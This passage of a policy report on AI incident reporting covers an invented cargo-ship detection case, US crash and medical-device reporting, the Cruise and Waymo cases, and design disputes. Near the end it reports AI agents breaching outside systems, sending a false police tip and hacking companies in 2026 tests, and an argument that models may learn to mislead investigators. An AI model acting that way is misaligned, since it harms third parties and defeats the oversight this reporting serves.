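- *Confidentiality.* The provider may warn other customers without naming the ship, and neither company may stop the other from informing an authority or investigator. Schnurr suggests that a trusted third party could check material too sensitive to hand over.
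- *Version support.* The provider keeps older versions ready to install, preserves each model file for several years, and gives notice before it changes a model or ends support.

The provider needs matching terms with the model's developer, but with shorter deadlines. If the developer has a week to reply, the provider can't keep a promise to advise the ship by dusk.

### Should the provider release the update?

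In the North Sea case, the provider produces a candidate update, version 4.2.2. It loses the fishing boat in 2 of the same 50 replays, compared with 46 for version 4.2.1. But on recordings of ordinary voyages, false alarms rise from 1.2 to 1.9 per 100 hours.

The first number is weaker evidence for the update than it seems. The version before 4.2.1 also lost the boat in 2 of 50 runs, so on this encounter the update does no better than a rollback. The reason to prefer the update is whatever else version 4.2.1 improved, which a rollback would lose. The provider has also spent weeks studying this one recording and may have tuned the software to it.

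False alarms rise from one every 83 hours to one every 53, or from 72 to 114 a year for a ship that spends 6,000 hours at sea. Even at that rate they matter, because this system steers without asking for approval, so a false alarm can turn the ship for no reason, possibly towards another vessel. The average also doesn't show when the alarms happen. If most of the new ones come on rainy nights in fishing grounds, the remote operator will get them when she is busiest and may learn to dismiss them. However, the increase may not be real. Over 1,000 hours of recordings, the two rates amount to 12 and 19 alarms, a difference that could easily be chance. Over 10,000 hours, they would amount to 120 and 190, which chance would be unlikely to explain.

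The provider can't weigh 44 fewer losses in a replay against 0.7 more false alarms per 100 hours, because the first figure concerns a single encounter and the second concerns ordinary sailing. Suppose the provider estimates from fleet recordings that version 4.2.1 loses track of a nearby boat once in 2,000 hours, or 0.05 times per 100 hours. Even if the update prevented every loss, the ships would have 14 extra false alarms for each loss prevented. That trade is worthwhile if a false alarm takes ten seconds of the remote operator's attention, but doubtful if each one turns a cargo ship off its course.

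Keeping the update back has a cost too. People are steering five ships by hand every night, and they also make mistakes.

Given these figures, the provider should not yet release the update for automatic steering at night. It could install version 4.2.2 in "shadow mode", where the software receives live sensor data and records what it would have done while people continue to steer. This would show where the false alarms cluster and how the update handles boats it has not encountered before. If the results are good, one ship could return to automatic night steering, with an alarm for vanishing objects, and the others could follow. The classification society and the crews should see both numbers before they agree.

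### How many quiet hours are enough?

After a month without a lost boat, the shipping company will want to know whether the update worked. The less likely such a month would have been without the update, the stronger the evidence that it did.

If losses happen independently and their rate stays constant at 1 in 2,000 hours after an update, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*T*/2,000). Over 2,000 hours this is 37%, so an update that changed nothing would look like a success more than a third of the time. Over 4,000 hours it is 14%.

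To claim with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen, the company needs a quiet period so long that the old rate would produce it no more than 5% of the time:

*e*^(−*T*/2,000) = 0.05

*T* = 2,000 × ln 20 ≈ 2,000 × 3.0 ≈ 6,000 hours

After *T* hours without an event, the 95% upper limit on the event rate is about 3/*T*. This is called the "rule of three" because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. With ten hours of darkness a night, five ships would need 120 nights to reach 6,000 hours. Sixty ships would need ten nights, so operators have a strong reason to pool their data.

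The result also shows only that the rate is below 1 in 2,000 hours. If one boat vanishes during that time, showing this takes about 9,500 hours instead of 6,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 20,000 would take 60,000 hours in which no boat vanishes. The old rate also has to be well established, and two or three events are too few for that.

A night on an empty ocean doesn't test how the system handles fishing boats, so counting encounters would be better than counting hours. Because the failure is silent, an hour can be counted as free of events only if somebody has checked the recording. Five ships in the same storm also don't provide five independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses this lack of independence with conservative Bayesian methods, which consider every starting belief that fits the available evidence and report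 the least favourable result. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, use a related method to calculate a worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure.

The provider therefore can't collect 6,000 hours of automatic steering before allowing it. Shadow mode can provide the evidence about lost boats, because the detector works the same way whether or not it controls the rudder. It is less informative about false alarms that would have turned the ship, because the ship doesn't turn and the sensors can't record what would have happened next.

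## What has reporting on cars and medical devices shown?

The cargo ship example is invented, so we can't check whether version 4.2.2 kept small boats on the display. Cars and medical devices provide real cases. For years, US law has required companies in both fields to report certain failures. Many of their products contain trained models, and much of the reporting data is public.

### The Standing General Order

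In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, ordered specified companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, as in a robotaxi, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed but require the driver to watch the road the whole time.

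The order applies only to the vehicle makers, equipment makers and robotaxi operators it names. There were 106 of them in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). A crash is reportable if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before it, which covers cases where the system hands control back just before impact.

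| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 system | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report | Report | Five calendar days after notice |
| A tow truck removed a vehicle | Report | No report | Five calendar days after notice |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000, or less if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
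| Important new facts about a crash from the first two rows | Update | Update | 15th of the next month |

"Notice" includes unverified allegations, so a newspaper article or a lawsuit is enough to start the reporting period. A car company therefore can't delay the deadline by investigating first, though an American aircraft manufacturer can. Late, incomplete or untruthful reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

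The form covers the vehicle, the road surface, what the vehicle hit, the injuries and the damage, and ends with a free-text narrative. NHTSA publishes most of this every month. Companies may request confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. The agency still sees all three, but they are the fields another developer would most want to read.

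Before June 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and update those reports within ten days. They also had to report every crash of an automated vehicle, however minor. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that the one-day deadline kept company staff on call at weekends, while the agency often began its follow-up several days later. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about notable crashes.

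NHTSA reviewed the order again in the spring of 2026 and left it unchanged. It declined to add near misses or distance driven to the reporting requirements because of the extra work for companies. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

### What the crash counts can and can't tell you

*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes between July 2021 and June 2025 in which an automated driving system had been engaged within the previous 30 seconds. All but 56 involved light vehicles, mostly robotaxis. Light-vehicle crashes rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, with another 434 in the first half of 2025.

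NHTSA's published files now run to 15 May 2026. In its paperwork estimates, the agency expects about 3,700 Level 2 reports a year, which it considers consistent with the number it has been receiving. It also expects about 5,400 crashes a year involving automated driving systems, about six times the pace of early 2025.

There are many more of these cars now, so growth like this doesn't mean that they are getting worse. Other drivers also cause a lot of the crashes. In 97% of the 446 rear-end collisions that Wiacek examined, another vehicle ran into the automated one. In about 60% of crashes with the system engaged, the automated vehicle had stopped. (A stationary car can still be at fault, for instance if it braked for a shadow.) Under the new rules, companies no longer report many minor bumps of this kind, which could be enough to explain a fall in the count after June 2025.

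Raw counts are no use for ranking companies either. Suppose one operator has 60 crashes in 30 million miles and another has 12 in 2 million. The first has more crashes, but its rate is 2 per million miles, compared with 6 for the second. The order doesn't collect mileage, so these rates can't be calculated from its data.

Mileage wouldn't be enough to compare Level 2 cars from different companies, because companies differ in how many crashes they find out about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page explains that some cars transmit data to the manufacturer almost at once, while other manufacturers depend on owners to complain and to mention that the system was on. If two carmakers' customers each had 100 reportable crashes, and one company learned of 95 through a data link while the other learned of only 20, the first would look almost five times as dangerous.

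Researchers comparing automated vehicles with human drivers have had to discard most of the records. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) excluded 25% of the unique records it examined because the event wasn't on a public road, a person was driving, or there was no crash. It then excluded 78% of the rest because they were less severe than the crashes people usually report to the police, which left about 165 of every 1,000 records. The institute asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location and to stop companies from redacting entire narratives.

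The agency answered that the order is an early-warning mechanism and isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. That is reasonable for finding defects, because an investigator can act on one strange crash without knowing how far the fleet drove. But it leaves the public without a good official answer about which company's cars are safer.

### Cruise: the missing twenty feet

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

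Another driver was largely responsible for the first collision. The dragging happened because the automated system wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to move out of traffic after a side impact.

Cruise staff had seen video of the dragging by the next morning. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met NHTSA that day. Staff left it out of their spoken summary at the meeting, and Cruise left it out of both its first written report under the Standing General Order and the ten-day update. In meetings with other officials, staff had meant to let the full video show the dragging, but the connection was poor and nobody described what the video showed.

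California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the omitted second movement from another government agency, then asked Cruise for the complete video. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Two weeks later Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision.

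The penalties came more slowly:

- In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle with California's utilities regulator, which also oversees robotaxi services.
- In September 2024 it agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty from NHTSA, with closer supervision of its reporting.
- In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

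These sums were trivial for a company that had been spending well over a billion dollars a year. Losing its permits hurt the company far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The report was mostly accurate, but it left out what the system did after the impact, which was the only part an engineer could have corrected. A reader would have learned the time, the place, the injury and the other driver's role, and would have concluded that the robotaxi had been unlucky. The present form has a field for the vehicle's movement before a crash, but movement afterwards goes in the narrative, which depends on the writer's candour and which companies can ask to keep confidential. A required entry for "what the vehicle did next, until someone switched it off" would have made it much harder to pass off this omission as brevity.

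In 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring one-day reports, partly because companies tend to call about serious crashes anyway. Cruise had talked to the agency within a day of its crash, but that conversation was misleading too.

### Waymo: a correction that didn't hold

Robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, began passing stopped school buses, apparently without hurting anyone. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing.

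Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the cause unusually clearly. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. The feature had been harmless until a different part of the software was updated, and regression tests are supposed to catch this kind of interaction.

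| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo's own monitoring finds |
| October | Waymo's engineers look into a rising number of cases and identify the behaviour |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a correction outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates every affected car |
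| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |

The first corrected car was on the road only 44 days after the first known case. Waymo owns the cars, so it didn't have to persuade anybody to install the update.

The Standing General Order requires reports of crashes, so it played no part in the discovery that a Waymo car had passed a stopped school bus without hitting anything. NHTSA's file for *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as what prompted the investigation. Much of the later evidence came from the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses have cameras on their stop arms. Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask about 19 incidents that the district had documented, whether the company had stopped driving at school pick-up times as the district had requested, and whether it planned a recall.

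By contrast, a report under the order prompted the investigation after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026, according to NHTSA's file *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026).

#### After the update

According to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, the Austin school district counted five more violations in November and another on 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the correction. Waymo filed its recall report nine days later and described the remedy as complete.

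The best-documented recurrence happened on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal accident investigator. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

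The cause here looks different from the one in the recall report. The November update stopped the cars from prioritizing a clear road for the bus over the duty to wait. The update could have worked as intended and still not prevented this event, because a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. A replay of the September cases would have shown the update working, since no remote assistant answers questions in a replay. Waymo had corrected one mechanism, but the hazard to the children was any car passing the bus for any reason.

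The NTSB was investigating another case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query", an investigation into whether a recall worked. NHTSA had found that most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo completed the update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The query was still open in late November.

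That majority doesn't prove the update was useless, because the later incidents had more time to happen. About 63 days passed between the wide release in mid-September and 17 November. If the later incidents ran to the end of March, they covered 134 days, a little over twice as long. An update that halved the daily rate would still have left slightly more incidents after it than before. Fleet growth, school holidays and closer attention from the school district also complicate the comparison. Waymo told St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026. That may mean a later change worked, though part of that period was the summer holiday.

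The recall report covered whether every car had the update, but not whether the problem had stopped. People outside the company supplied the evidence on the second question.

NHTSA opened an investigation of the robotaxi developer Avride in May 2026 after 16 crashes, including some in which its robotaxis changed lanes into other vehicles. Avride filed a software recall for 223 vehicles in August, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. It is not yet known whether the correction works.

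### How medical-device reporting works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, including programs that look for tumours or bleeding in scans. Its reporting rules predate AI and treat a trained model like any other device.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to, or a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days; 5 working days if urgent action is necessary |
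| Hospital | A death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | A serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Doctors and patients | Anything they think worth reporting | FDA, voluntarily | None |

As written, the reporting rules for medical devices are better than what shipping has, because they cover malfunctions in which nobody was hurt and require hospitals to tell the manufacturer about serious injuries.

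The reporting rules are weakest when somebody catches a failure before it causes harm. In the invented case of the scan with bleeding in the brain, the hospital would have to report if the three-hour delay might have contributed to a serious injury. If a radiologist had opened the scan after five minutes, the hospital would have had no duty to tell anyone. The manufacturer's duty would also be doubtful, because if its documentation says that the software finds 90% of bleeds, a missed bleed can count as one of the other 10% and not as a malfunction.

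### What studies of the reports found

Researchers have mostly used MAUDE, the FDA's public database of these reports. In *More than Algorithms* (2023), Lyell and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to describe what goes wrong with machine-learning devices. They read the narratives of 266 events reported between 2015 and October 2021 and sorted them by their consequences and by whether the problem lay in the device or in how people used it.

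| Consequence | Share of the 266 events |
|---|---|
| Hazard that could have caused harm | 66% |
| Actual harm | 16% |
| Disruption to care | 9% |
| Near miss, where someone intervened | 4% |
| No harm or consequence | 3% |
| Complaint | 2% |

Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of events. A poor image can cause a sound model to fail, as a wet lens might on the cargo ship. Only 7% of events were problems with how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm. Going by the rounded figures, roughly half of the use problems hurt someone, compared with about one in eight of the device problems. The ratio is uncertain because there were fewer than 20 use problems, and people may be more likely to report a misuse when it has hurt somebody.

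The 16% is a share of reports. It can't be read as the chance that an AI device will harm a patient, because nobody knows how many scans the devices processed or how many failures went unreported.

In 2024, Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about medical devices with machine learning to see whether a reader could tell if the AI was involved. The AI might have contributed in 108 of them (25%), and 148 (35%) didn't contain enough information to decide. The remaining 40% concerned something else. Problems with other parts of an AI device, such as its cables or screen, can also lead to a report.

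A 2025 study by Babic and colleagues, *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, examined 823 devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023 and found 943 reports about them. A handful of products accounted for nearly all of the reports, so most devices had none. It is likely that hospitals hardly used some of these devices and that nobody noticed or reported the failures of others, though it is possible that none failed.

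Babic and colleagues also found much missing data, and argued that the categories don't suit machine-learning systems. The form works for a device that breaks on a particular day, but it has no obvious place to report a model that grows less accurate as a hospital's patients or scanners change, or one that gives different answers to nearly identical images. The form identifies a device by details such as its model and serial numbers. A device identifier can include the software version, but the form has no field for which trained model was running or how it performed on similar patients.

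Recalls show what happened after someone found a fault. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, and 109 of those recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of FDA authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation. So manufacturers do correct these products, often early, but a trial on real patients would probably have found some of the faults before sale.

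### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For a model that might benefit from retraining every few months, this is slow, and it can discourage corrections. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The plan has three parts:

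- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might affect one another

The plan for the brain-scan software might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner. The update would have to find at least 92% of bleeds and wrongly flag no more than 10% of healthy scans, on test images that the engineers had never used for training. If it found 94% and flagged 8%, the manufacturer could release it without another application. The update would fail if it flagged 13%, even if it still found 94% of bleeds, and the old version would stay in use. Extending the software to children would probably fall outside the plan.

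This arrangement can speed up corrections after an incident report. If a hospital reports that the software misses bleeds on one make of scanner, and the plan already covers new scanners, the manufacturer can release a correction as soon as it passes tests that the FDA agreed to beforehand. A similar arrangement for ships would let a provider retrain its system on small craft at night without waiting for 15 flag states to approve the change.

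Such a plan works only for changes that somebody foresaw. Waymo's engineers are unlikely to have written one for software that wrongly judges that the car is obstructing a school bus, and the most valuable incident reports are those that reveal a weakness nobody had listed. A safety correction may also look like a routine update. A manufacturer that changes a device to reduce a risk to health must generally report this to the FDA within ten working days, even if it has a plan. But the manufacturer decides which kind of change it is making, and a hospital that receives an update labelled "version 3.4, improved scanner support" may never learn that version 3.3 had been missing bleeds.

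### Did the reporting reduce harm?

Nobody has shown that reporting duties have reduced harm, and the available data would make this very hard to show. A convincing study would compare the rate of harm with and without a reporting duty, for similar systems in similar use. NHTSA's order has applied since robotaxis were rare, its reporting thresholds have changed, and it does not require mileage data. The FDA's rules are decades older than the AI devices they now cover. A rising number of reports could mean more failures, more devices or more honest reporting, and a falling number is just as ambiguous.

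The individual cases are more informative, but reporting had different effects in them. Waymo found the school-bus fault through its own monitoring and might well have corrected it on the same day even without a regulator. Outside reports mattered later, when they showed that cars were still passing buses. In the Cruise case, the official report probably delayed the response because it directed attention to the other driver. The suspension and the recall came only after officials had seen the full video.

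Both car cases depended on evidence that the company didn't control or couldn't withhold for long. A school district had cameras on its buses, and several agencies were asking about the same crash. Such evidence is rarer for medical software. When the software misses something on a scan, the only witness may be a radiologist who corrects the reading without reporting the error.

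## Why do reports go missing, and what would help?

Missing and weak reports have at least six causes, and most remedies address only one or two of them. For example, a radiologist who corrects a missed finding may not report it because she fears blame, is busy, or doesn't know that anyone wants to hear about it. Legal protection would help only if she fears blame.

### Six causes and their remedies

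Some failures go unreported because nobody notices them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries formally look for near misses as part of detecting incidents, and that AI has no widely used equivalent. The remedy is to search for these failures deliberately and to accept reports from more kinds of people. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife, which estimated that 91% of them were reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. At sea, fishing skippers and harbour staff could similarly supply reports and add details.

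Other people notice a failure but don't know where to report it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 entries on serious incident reporting, 78 of which record that no rule exists. Only two of the UK's 44 provisions across the four areas studied concerned incident reporting. These figures cover general-purpose AI. The master of a British ship does have a number to call, but an engineer who finds a fault in the provider's laboratory has no equivalent. Two simple remedies are named contacts and a single form that goes to everyone who needs the report. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recommends that operators inform the provider and the authority at the same time, so that a slow provider can't delay the report to the authority. Under the EU's AI Act, operators inform the provider first.

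Fear of blame affects individuals and companies differently. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) takes from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson the lesson that "blame is the enemy of safety". It suggests a just culture, in which staff can speak openly and the company spends its money on improvements instead of legal defence. That would help the officer who silenced an alarm more than a company that expects a lawsuit. As Hoefer explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff would want. The European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes, but this assurance doesn't in itself keep those facts out of court. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes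 legal "safe harbours" that would protect companies from liability arising from their reports.

Companies also withhold details to protect trade secrets. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to engineers reproducing the failure, and to courts. The public version would replace the narrative with categories broad enough to cover many reports each. For the cargo ship, "small vessel lost at night" might be suitable. A category as broad as "perception error" would protect the provider's secrets but be useless to another crew. Leaving out the narrative could also lose unusual facts, such as what Cruise's robotaxi did after the first impact, because they may not be recorded anywhere else in the report.

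Narrow legal definitions exclude many events that people notice and would be willing to report. Adding near misses would help, but a law can also be too narrow in which systems it covers. New York's RAISE Act covers models according to the resources used to train them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, recommend looking at a system's autonomy, its setting and the tools it can use. By those criteria, a small detection model that steers a ship would matter more than a large model that drafts letters. Definitions can also be adjustable. Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* (2026) that authorities fighting money laundering revise their reporting thresholds over time rather than fixing them in legislation.

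Finally, people stop reporting when nothing seems to come of it. The AI Act requires a provider to investigate a serious incident, but according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) it does not specifically require the provider to report the result. Companies may not know what happens to the information they share, either. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how that information is used. A contract requiring the provider to give a final answer by a deadline would help.

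### What happened when AI developers had something to report

Several leading AI developers had incidents in 2026 that tested these arrangements. These incidents show what companies do when the law leaves the timing and content of a report largely to them. All of them arose in development and testing, not in safety-critical equipment in service, so they are not evidence of how often AI fails on a ship or in an aircraft.

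| Incident | Whom the company told | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | The public and the EU's AI Office | Breach in July; outside investigators published findings in August |
| An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare | The Australian government, through a general public inbox | A month after OpenAI discovered it |
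| An Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department | The US government | Applications in May and August; public disclosure in October |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police | The police department | Tip in July; Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October |

The Australian and Philadelphia delays had different causes. In the Australian case, OpenAI knew about the breach and waited to report it. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. In Philadelphia, most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed anything. If a law had required notice within 24 hours of discovery, the Australian government would have heard roughly a month sooner, but the police would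 have heard only days sooner. The remedy in Philadelphia would have been better monitoring.

Google took even longer to tell the public about an incident. Its Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Fischer and Presta found that Google disclosed this nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Reporting laws contributed little to public knowledge of recent incidents. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, found that the public learned of them from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that AI agents had breached, and government evaluators. California officials concluded that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, use essentially the same definition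 as California's, and Fischer and Presta judge that no such incident has clearly met it.

In Europe, it is less clear whether the Hugging Face breach had to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch consider it reportable under the AI Act. Fischer and Presta think this is uncertain, because the breach caused no death, injury or serious property damage, and the Commission's guidance that cybersecurity breaches count isn't binding. OpenAI reported it anyway, but the AI Office then found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

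### Four disputes about design

#### Compulsory or voluntary reports?

The argument for compulsory reporting is that a voluntary scheme lets the companies with the most to hide stay silent and lets the others report when it suits them. The 2026 delays support this argument. But a compulsory report can still omit important facts, as Cruise's did when it left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Matias and Zhang also warn that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong standards on conflicts of interest.

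Supporters of voluntary reporting can answer that staff will describe doubts, confusing displays and small mistakes that no legal definition covers, as pilots do in NASA's confidential scheme. Staff will stop reporting these if the office that invites their reports can also fine them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that few systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two aims often require opposite designs, and it suggests building separate systems. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, alongside its compulsory rules.

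Supporters of mandatory reporting and supporters of voluntary reporting often have different reporters in mind. A shipping company, for example, should have to report a serious near miss, and its remote operator should be free to add what the company left out.

#### Confidential or public reports?

People will often share information only if it is kept confidential. IFALPA's *AI in Civil Aviation*, a position paper from airline pilots' associations, explains that pilots, controllers and mechanics consent to the collection of data about their work on the condition that it stays confidential and is used only for safety monitoring and investigation. If an airline used this data to discipline a pilot, her colleagues would have good reason to withdraw their consent.

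Publishing reports lets outsiders check whether a correction worked, as the Austin school district did with Waymo's cars. It also warns people the company doesn't know, such as a ship's second owner. A rule could largely meet both needs by requiring the product, version, conditions and remedy to be published, while keeping names and raw recordings private.

That compromise works less well in a small industry. If only one company runs remotely supervised cargo ships on the North Sea, removing its name from a report about a fishing boat does little to hide its identity. The receiving body could wait until it has several similar reports and publish them together, but urgent warnings shouldn't wait, because the safety of other crews should come first. The law should then protect any reporter whom readers identify.

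#### One AI body or existing regulators?

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that existing authorities could deal with many of the risks that incident reports reveal, perhaps without new AI-specific powers. A maritime authority already understands collision rules and can detain a ship, while a new AI agency would have to learn those rules and might never get the power to detain ships.

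But a maritime authority won't hear about a harbour crane or a drone that uses the same camera model. Only a body that receives reports from all three sectors could connect them. In 2024 Shaffer Shane, writing for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, proposed that the government department responsible for technology build this capacity. The department might begin with a pilot database for the most urgent gaps and eventually collect reports from every UK regulator.

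This version of a central body is hard to object to because it would receive copies of reports without replacing any existing authority. A ship's master would still call the maritime authority. It would work only if reports identified the underlying model, which most of the sector forms discussed so far don't require. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend reviewing existing powers for gaps. One gap is that no maritime authority can restrict a software version on ships of every flag.

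#### Company investigation or an independent board?

The provider has the model, the test equipment and the engineers, so it can start investigating within the hour. An independent board would need weeks to reach the same point, and no board could examine every near miss, so if the provider doesn't investigate, usually nobody will.

A provider that investigates its own incident is judging its own product. GovAI found that the voluntary investigations of some 2026 incidents produced concrete lessons but were too limited in scope to answer some important questions. EU rules did not require an independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach. *The Law of Stop* proposes enforceable rights for outside evaluators to inspect models, contest a company's findings and get answers from the supervising authority. It compares this with a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to place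 independent evaluators inside AI companies with the same access as employees and a right to publish. Evaluators inside a company would learn a great deal, but they might come to share its view of what matters.

Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators, and that there is no reliable scientific way to minimise this problem. It concerns advanced AI agents much more than a boat detector. Anyone investigating an agent's failure should therefore rely more on logs of its actions than on its own account of them.

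Providers could investigate ordinary near misses, with tests agreed beforehand, while an independent board investigates deaths and a selection of serious near misses. The board should choose which near misses it investigates, because companies would probably not offer the embarrassing ones.

### Could EU AI law borrow aviation's separation?

Ansari describes a proposal by the legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis, in *Incident reporting and investigation under the AI Act* (2026), to improve the AI Act's reporting rules with two principles from aviation. The proposal would separate safety reporting from liability and create independent authorities to investigate incidents. Ansari adds that without a clear division between operators, regulators and investigators, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

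The Act largely combines these roles. The provider investigates itself and reports to an authority that must act where necessary, which can include a recall. Providers that fail to report can be fined. A provider's lawyer who reviews a draft report knows that the authority receiving it can act against the company.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests a similar change to Article 73, combining a duty to report with non-punitive treatment of the person reporting. It cites the EU's aviation reporting regulation as evidence that the two can coexist.

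The main argument against giving companies immunity for incidents they report is that fear of liability makes them careful. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that clearer liability and more documentation would improve safety at AI developers, and would add less cost and delay than people usually claim. With immunity, a company could release a poorly tested update, report the first collision promptly and leave the victims to bear the loss.

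Under aviation's rules, victims can still sue, and gross negligence has no protection. An AI rule could do the same by restricting the use of the report itself while leaving the ship's logs, test records and release notes available to a court. The fishing boat's owner could then still prove that the provider had never tested version 4.2.1 on wooden boats, but he couldn't quote the remote operator's account against her. With that limit, the proposal is compatible with the case for liability.

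#### What would transfer

Aviation's protection was designed for people with licences. A pilot who reports a mistake could lose her licence, so the FAA's waiver of penalties is valuable to her. Ships' officers hold certificates, so a similar waiver could work for them. A machine-learning engineer usually has no licence and is more likely to worry about her job or a confidentiality agreement, so she needs protection from her employer more than from a regulator.

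Companies need a different incentive. IAPS suggests that developers pay a kind of bond when they join a reporting scheme and gradually get it back if they take part in good faith. Someone would have to judge good faith, which is difficult when the offence is failing to report. Still, a bond rewards companies for participating over many years, whereas a safe harbour is valuable mainly to a company that already has something to disclose.

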